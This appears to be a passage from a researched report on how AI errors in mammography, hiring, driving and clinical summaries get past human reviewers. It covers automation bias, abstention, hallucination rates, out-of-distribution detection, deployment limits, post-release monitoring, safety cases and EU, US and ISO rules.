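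People who follow a tool too closely can still do better with it than without it if the tool is seldom wrong. This probably explains why radiologists in the Swedish screening trial found more cancers with AI. Suppose very experienced radiologists would get 75% of Dratsch's mammograms right with no suggestion. With suggestions that are right 95% of the time, they would get 0.95 × 82.3% + 0.05 × 45.5% = 80.5% right. If the suggestions were right only 70% of the time, as in the main part of the experiment, they would get 71.3% right, worse than working alone.

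### Choosing applicants with a biased assistant

Wilson and colleagues recruited 528 people online to shortlist applicants for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three. Two applicants were White and qualified, two were equally qualified and from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one was clearly unqualified. Anyone who rejected the unqualified applicant therefore had to choose more people from one group than the other. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, so they knew exactly how biased these were.

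The results for well-paid jobs were:

| Recommendations | AI favoured White applicants | People favoured White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Only White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| No White applicants | 0% | 9% |

People copied the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted it only slightly when it was extreme. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor partly followed them. When the AI recommended no White applicants for these jobs, these people were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White applicants than without AI.

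Following the recommendation was less careless than it looks, because the four good applicants were equally qualified and a participant lost nothing by using it to break a tie. The software also never recommended the unqualified applicant, so the experiment can't show whether people would accept a clearly bad recommendation. Most participants had little or no experience of hiring, and professional recruiters might behave differently.

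The result still undermines the claim that human review removes bias. A recruiter with one shortlist may be unable to tell that the tool favours a group, because each recommendation is defensible and the pattern appears only over many decisions. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short partly for this reason.

Taking an implicit association test before assessing applicants may have reduced the effect of stereotypes. The test uses reaction times to measure how strongly people link racial groups with high or low status. Participants who took it first were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic applicants for well-paid jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant but none of the individual comparisons was, so the finding is promising but not conclusive. The test seems to have affected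 people's stereotypes more than their reliance on the software.

### Drivers who have to take over

A driver travelling at high speed has very little time to correct the software's mistakes. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control when prompted in non-emergency conditions. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the system and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds. The slowest drivers took more than 20 seconds.

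*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, a 2019 analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, found that drivers took back control faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. A fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one, since a driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is wrong.

These times are most relevant to Level 3 cars, which signal the driver to take over. A Level 2 car may give no warning, because its software can't warn the driver about a pedestrian it has failed to detect. The driver has to notice the danger unprompted, which the Uber supervisor in Tempe failed to do.

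Driver monitoring systems measure pressure on the steering wheel or track the driver's eyes with a camera, and they sound a warning when attention seems to lapse. In its first ratings of these safeguards, in March 2024, the IIHS rated 11 of 14 driver assistance systems "poor". Later that year it reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with the Autopilot assistance system for a month. The drivers triggered more than 3,800 attention warnings over some 12,000 miles, but the number of warnings that escalated fell by more than half after the first week.

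Monitoring clearly changed what these drivers did. They may have become more attentive, or they may have only learned to nudge the wheel in time. A camera is harder to fool than a wheel sensor, but it only detects where a driver is looking, and a driver looking at the road may still be thinking about something else.

### Why people miss errors

People have a reason to stop checking software that is usually right. If it is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who carefully checks 50 cases a day finds an error about once every two days, and the other 99 checks seem like wasted effort. Fluent writing may have a similar effect. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which well-structured summaries of made-up research easily persuaded doctors to act on them. Warnings don't reliably help. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging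 Reporting*, clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even when researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

Time pressure and fatigue make careful checks less likely. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 bowel examinations in Montreal, about half of them with software that marks possible growths on the screen. In a doctor's first three procedures of the day, the detection rate was 49.9% with the software and 39.4% without it. In later procedures, it was 39.9% with the software and 40.9% without it. Tiredness alone would probably have lowered both rates, which suggests that doctors had started to ignore the alerts.

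Many reviewers also know nothing about the case beyond what the software tells them. A doctor who examined the patient can compare a summary with what they remember, but one who has only the summary can check little more than whether it sounds plausible. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. Explaining the software's reasoning doesn't consistently solve this and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers.

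### Whether routine use erodes skill

Reviewers can catch errors only as long as they keep the skill to recognise them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopies in late 2021. The centres used the software only on some days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after they got used to it. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The true drop could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

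Loss of skill is one possible explanation, but the doctors may also have looked less carefully because they were busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382 over periods of similar length. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

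Another of their figures gives reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. Even with the software switched on, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, below the 28.4% the doctors had achieved before they had it. A change in patients or workload would explain this at least as well as three months of lost practice.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports a later trial that followed 13 doctors over 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. The seven inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rates before and after were almost the same, so these doctors had neither lost skill nor clearly learned anything.

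*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on skill loss inconsistent, which is fair. Neither study can show what happens to doctors who train with the software from the start and never have to work without it.

### Designs that improve review

One remedy is to have people judge a case before they see the software's answer, so that they have their own view to compare with it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think first, with 199 participants. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs lowest.

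In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI, those who had to record their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. In the formula above, judging first therefore raises both c and o, so it helps most when the software makes many errors and the reviewer is good at the task.

Software can also direct reviewers' attention by showing how uncertain each answer is. Suppose a reviewer has time to check 100 of 1,000 answers carefully, and 50 of the 1,000 are wrong. A random selection of 100 would contain about five errors. If the 100 least certain answers contained 30, the reviewer could correct six times as many with the same effort. But if the stated uncertainty were unrelated to the actual errors, the reviewer would do no better than with a random selection, and might trust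 the other 900 answers too much.

Even informative confidence scores aren't enough if the reviewer knows nothing that the software doesn't. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people decide when to trust a model, but didn't by themselves make the decisions that people and the model reached together more accurate. They suggest that people also need knowledge of their own to make up for the model's mistakes.

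A more modest approach is to make summaries easier to check for errors. At NYU Langone Health in New York, resident doctors edited a smaller share of AI-written summaries, but senior doctors flagged more inaccuracies in them. The hospital has since linked every fact in a summary to its source, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The links should help with made-up statements, because a reader can see at once that the record doesn't support them. They may help less when the AI misreads a two-letter abbreviation, since the link would lead to the same abbreviation.

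All these designs take time, and hospitals and employers often buy the software to save time. A doctor who has to write a summary before seeing the AI's draft saves no time. Requiring an independent judgement on only a random sample of cases would take less time. It wouldn't catch most errors, but it would let a hospital estimate how many its reviewers miss.

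## Whether abstaining, restricting use and monitoring reduce the risk

Because human reviewers miss many errors, developers also try to stop doubtful answers from reaching anyone. They can let a system decline hard cases, restrict where it is used, and monitor how it performs after release.

### What a system gains by declining to answer

A system that abstains gives up some answers in exchange for fewer mistakes among the rest. Take a hypothetical scan reader that would get 100 of 1,000 scans wrong, but is usually less confident about those scans:

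| Scans answered | Wrong answers | Error among answers | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 900 | 40 | 4.4% | 40 |
| 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 120 |
| 500 | 5 | 1% | 405 |

Declining the first 100 scans removes 60 errors and loses 40 correct answers. Going from 800 answers to 500 removes only 15 more errors and loses another 285 correct answers. The best number of scans to decline depends on how bad an error is compared with a referral. Abstaining works only if the reader's confidence is related to its errors.

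In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023), Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested abstaining on stored British mammograms. Their software used an AI model's score to decide whether to accept the model's answer or defer to clinicians. It reduced false alarms by 25% compared with the usual two readers, without missing more cancers. Because this was a simulation, it doesn't show how clinicians would behave if they received only the hard cases.

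*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods for deciding when Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, should abstain. The first told the model how confident it had to be before answering. The second asked the model whether its own answer was true and converted the response into a probability. The third used a separate selector, trained on 8,000 of the model's answers to tell right ones from wrong ones. The required confidence was 65% or 85%, and the table gives the combined results for two sets of factual questions.

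| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Model's own confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the confidence filter and made fewer mistakes, but the researchers had trained and calibrated it on TriviaQA questions. On NQ-Open, 43% of the answers it released were wrong, although it was supposed to release only answers with at least a 65% chance of being right. The true error rates are lower, because the automatic grading rejected some correct answers that were worded differently. Even after Terven and colleagues corrected the grading of a sample by hand, they couldn't show that the selector did better on NQ-Open than a system that never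 answers. A change in the questions can therefore make the safeguard less reliable, as well as the model.

Checking whether a model repeats its answer has a different weakness, because a consistent mistake passes the check. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built a filter that blocked answers if they varied between attempts or had little support in the supplied text. When two sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o picked one and repeated it consistently, so the filter let through seven of ten answers that it should have blocked. Telling the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient fixed this, but the model then declined one of ten questions that it could have answered. With so few questions, these rates are very uncertain.

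### How often current language models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with factual questions on subjects such as health, law and engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test of 6,000 questions. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all questions the model answered wrongly, answered only partly or declined. The rate leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all answers are wrong.

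The rates of leading models in late 2026 ranged from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The firm's main score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. One can use it to work out how many answers were wrong, and how the models would rank if mistakes were more expensive:

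| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if a mistake costs 1 point | Score if a mistake costs 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | about −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 54 | about 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | about −90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | about 29 |

Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly and has the best published score, but it still gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining on roughly 57% of the questions it can't answer correctly. If the penalty for a wrong answer were nine points, Argon would move from last place to first. The last column describes only the answers the models actually gave, and they might abstain more if their instructions stated the higher penalty. The questions test recall, so error rates may be quite different when a model summarises a supplied patient record.

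How often a model guesses depends on more than how much it knows. Opus 5.5 answers somewhat more questions correctly than Carbon, but guesses more than four times as often on the rest. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest guessing rates that Artificial Analysis lists, at 8%. This is consistent with the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models guess partly because of incentives.

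### Why recognising an unfamiliar input is also approximate

Confidence scores are least reliable on out-of-distribution inputs, so many developers add a detector for such inputs. It scores how unusual an input is, for instance by its distance from the training examples, and triggers abstention if the score passes a threshold. The detector is itself a learned system, and its developers can't collect examples of every kind of input it might receive.

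Training a model to estimate how probable each image is, then rejecting the improbable ones, can fail to screen out unfamiliar images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on. The house-number pictures are smoother and simpler, and the models' probabilities depended heavily on such low-level features.

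Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no method can learn to detect inputs unlike its training data in full generality. Detection becomes possible under extra conditions, such as a clear separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Those conditions may hold when a chest X-ray model receives a knee X-ray, but they are much less likely to hold when it receives a chest X-ray from a slightly different machine from those used in training.

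When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most alarms from a detector designed to catch them are false, as with alerts for a rare illness. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity correctly rejects 95 of them and wrongly rejects 4,995 ordinary ones. Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error, since a car may classify its first unicyclist correctly and miss an ordinary pedestrian.

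### Limits on where a system works

An operational design domain avoids some of this difficulty because makers exclude whole categories of unfamiliar conditions in advance. A robotaxi that never drives in snow doesn't have to recognise each strange snowy scene. But the limit works only if something enforces it. In March 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB listed Tesla's failure to restrict the system to the conditions it was designed for as a contributing factor. The board had already recommended such restrictions after a very similar crash in Florida in 2016.

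Waymo's low crash rates come from cars that stay within enforced limits, which is encouraging. Nobody has tested the same cars outside those limits, so the data can't show how much of the safety is due to the limits. Some limits are also hard for the car to check. It can use a map to check whether a road is in the permitted area, but it has to judge from its sensors whether fog has become too thick.

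Medical device makers use similar limits. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. It is meant for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, it works with a specified camera, and it rejects poor images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 patients in primary care clinics, in which the software had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%. It could give a result for about 96% of patients, so the restrictions left few people in the intended group without one. The limits matter because the trial did not measure the software's accuracy for patients outside that group.

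### Independent checks, fallback stops and remote help

A rule-based check can catch a learned component's mistake when detecting the danger is easier than performing the whole task. For example, a car can brake for an object ahead based on the object's distance and speed, without identifying it as a bicycle. In Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, the company's own braking system usually avoided hitting the pedestrian, which supports this approach.

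Larger-scale evidence comes from human drivers. Cicchino (2017), of the IIHS, found in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* that cars with both collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars with neither. This shows that a separate system can prevent many crashes without information about why the driver failed. However, these drivers were people, not AI systems, and some braking systems use learned detectors themselves.

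Hospitals and employers have fewer opportunities for such checks. An insulin pump can refuse any dose above a fixed limit, which prevents an extreme overdose but not a wrong dose within the limit. A hiring program can confirm that an applicant holds a required licence, but no simple rule can show that a low score was deserved. Independent checks therefore offer little protection against wrong rejections.

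Fallback stops are for when the system can no longer operate safely because a sensor has broken or conditions have changed. Stopping is usually a good default on a quiet street but a poor one on a motorway or a railway crossing. Most of the public evidence comes from fallbacks that went wrong, such as the Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. Successful stops rarely make the news, so these cases can't show how often fallbacks work. In medicine and hiring, stopping means giving no answer, which is safe only if someone else then deals with the patient or applicant.

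Remote assistance helps with scenes that are ambiguous to the software, but the assistants can also make mistakes. In one Waymo case, an assistant wrongly said that a school bus had no active signals. Many cars can also need help at the same moment, as happened during the San Francisco power cut. A company could test for both problems by sending assistants queries with known answers and by simulating a citywide failure.

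### Watching a system after release

Drift detection means checking a released system for changes in its inputs, outputs or error rate. Inputs are the quickest to check. A hospital can compare this month's patients with last year's and raise an alarm if their ages or test results have shifted. However, a shift in inputs may be harmless, and accuracy may fall even if the inputs stay the same, for example when doctors start treating a disease differently.

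Measuring the error rate directly takes longer, because someone has to establish the right answers. If a tool's error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, a hospital would need to check about 400 cases to have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 20 cases a week, that would take about 20 weeks.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) compared these approaches on chest X-rays in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. The model's overall performance changed little when COVID-19 arrived, even though the images clearly changed. Methods that examined the images could detect the change, but how well they did so depended heavily on the number of images. A hospital therefore has reason to monitor both performance and the images, and a small hospital may notice a problem much later than a large one.

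A staged release limits how many people a bad update can reach before anyone notices. A company might send new driving software to 50 cars first and to the whole fleet a week later. If each car drives 200 miles a day, the trial covers 70,000 miles. A fault that causes an incident every 100,000 miles on average would still have about a 50% chance of causing none during the trial. Hospitals can more safely test a new tool by running it without showing staff its alerts and comparing its scores with what happens to patients, as the two Boston studies of Epic's sepsis model did. However, this doesn't show how staff will react to the alerts.

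Oversight of clinical AI after release is patchy. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) examined the approval documents of 692 devices and found that only 9% included a prospective study for post-market surveillance. Companies may have monitored other devices without describing it there. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of American hospitals and found that, of those using predictive models, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on local data and 44% had checked them for bias. It is worrying that so many hospitals skip the local check, because Epic's sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds in different hospitals.

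### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, such as "this car poses no more risk to pedestrians than a human driver on these streets". The developer divides this into smaller claims about detection, braking and remote help, and attaches test results or proofs to each. Reviewers then look for gaps, such as braking tests done only on dry roads. UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, is based on this method.

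The method suits learned systems because it can combine different kinds of evidence and record the assumptions behind each. For example, a statistical bound might support one claim, while a proof about a simple backup system supports another. The method also shows which evidence an update invalidates.

A safety case can also give false reassurance. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and left many other hazards unresolved. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A company that writes its own safety case also has an incentive to confirm what it already believes, so independent critics are essential.

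*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes safety cases for clinical AI that can act, for example by placing orders. The evidence would have to cover the specific hospital and task, and the software would lose its permission to act whenever the conditions supporting the safety case no longer held. The paper leaves open whether this would improve care or be practical for a busy hospital, and both would need testing.

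### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act classifies AI for recruiting and evaluating applicants as high-risk. It does the same for AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. For these systems, the Act as adopted in 2024 includes several duties that bear on approximate output:

- Providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum percentage.
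- They must assess foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
- Their training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and setting concerned.
- People must be able to oversee the system, override it and stop it, and providers must enable them to stay aware of automation bias.
- Providers must monitor the system after sale. Employers and hospitals that use it must monitor it too, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

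Most of these duties are not yet in force. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the deadline for employment systems to December 2, 2027 without changing the obligations on risk management, data and human oversight. The deadline for AI in medical devices and other products covered by other EU safety laws is August 2028. Medical devices must already meet separate EU rules on clinical evidence and surveillance.

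The amendments kept the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Raposo (2026) thinks, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, that the law demands too much of high-risk systems and the delay only postponed the problem. But the requirement to state a system's accuracy seems modest. An employer buying a screening tool could hardly judge it without that figure, and would also need to know which applicants it applies to.

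In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device that uses machine learning can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan might allow retraining on data from more hospitals, provided that sensitivity on a fresh test set stays above 85%. A new intended use would normally need a separate application. These plans let manufacturers correct errors quickly, but their value depends on tests that detect new errors as well as confirm that the device still performs well where it did before.

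International engineers have published a technical report on the same problem, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024). It gives guidance and imposes no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes by whether engineers can show that it is safe:

| Class | What engineers can do |
|---|---|
| I | Apply existing functional safety standards |
| II | Meet the safety goals with additional methods, such as extra testing and supervision |
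| III | Neither, with the methods now known |

The report also distinguishes AI that makes a safety decision from AI that only helps engineers design a system, and describes how conventional software can supervise a learned component. This guidance is more useful than a general ban on machine learning in safety functions. However, engineers still have to take the hardest step, which is deciding whether the extra methods are enough to put a large network in Class II.

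### Readable models, exclusion or measured risk

Some researchers think these safeguards start too late and developers should choose a different kind of model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) makes the best-known argument for models whose reasoning a person can follow directly, such as a short list of rules. A common alternative is to keep a complex model and add software that explains its answers. Rudin objects that the explanation only approximates the model. If it matches the model 90% of the time, it misdescribes the other 10%, and if it always matched, it could replace the model.

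Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and test results, many models often fit about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. For example, three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending.

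*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes data in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than those without it, because hospitals had treated them more intensively. A model trained on these data could learn that asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous and recommend sending patients with asthma home. A doctor can see and remove this rule in an interpretable model, but the same mistake in a neural network may go unnoticed.

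People don't always use this advantage. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked participants to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments, perhaps because the details distracted them. Epic's first sepsis model was also a simple weighted sum, but it missed two thirds of the cases at Michigan, and outsiders couldn't easily inspect its formula because it was proprietary. Rudin's argument is strong for sepsis scores and hiring data, where developers should at least report how a simple model performs. It is weaker for camera images, because nobody has found a short list of rules that recognises pedestrians.

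Another option is to keep learned systems out of some decisions entirely. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that tools that make decisions about people by predicting their futures share recurring flaws, including predicting a poor substitute for the real goal and training on data that don't match the people affected. It argues that developers should show that a tool avoids these flaws before anyone uses it. Since February 2025, EU law has generally barred employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions. Exclusion makes most sense where mistakes stay hidden and those affected can't contest them. But people then make the decision, and in the Philippine trial human interviewers led the firm to miss good applicants whom AI interviews would have found.

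Kalra and Groves (2017) argue in *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report on driverless cars, that waiting for better systems also leads to deaths. In most of their modelled scenarios, introducing cars that were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until the cars were 75% or 90% safer, partly because the cars improved faster once they were in use. However, a 10% improvement would be hard to confirm, because demonstrating even a 20% lower death rate would take billions of miles of driving.

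The case for accepting a measured risk is therefore strongest when the system's advantage is large enough to measure, as it is for AI-supported mammography and for Waymo's record on injury crashes. An employer that uses a tool to reject applicants automatically usually has no such measurement, but could get one by interviewing a small random sample of the applicants the tool would have rejected.
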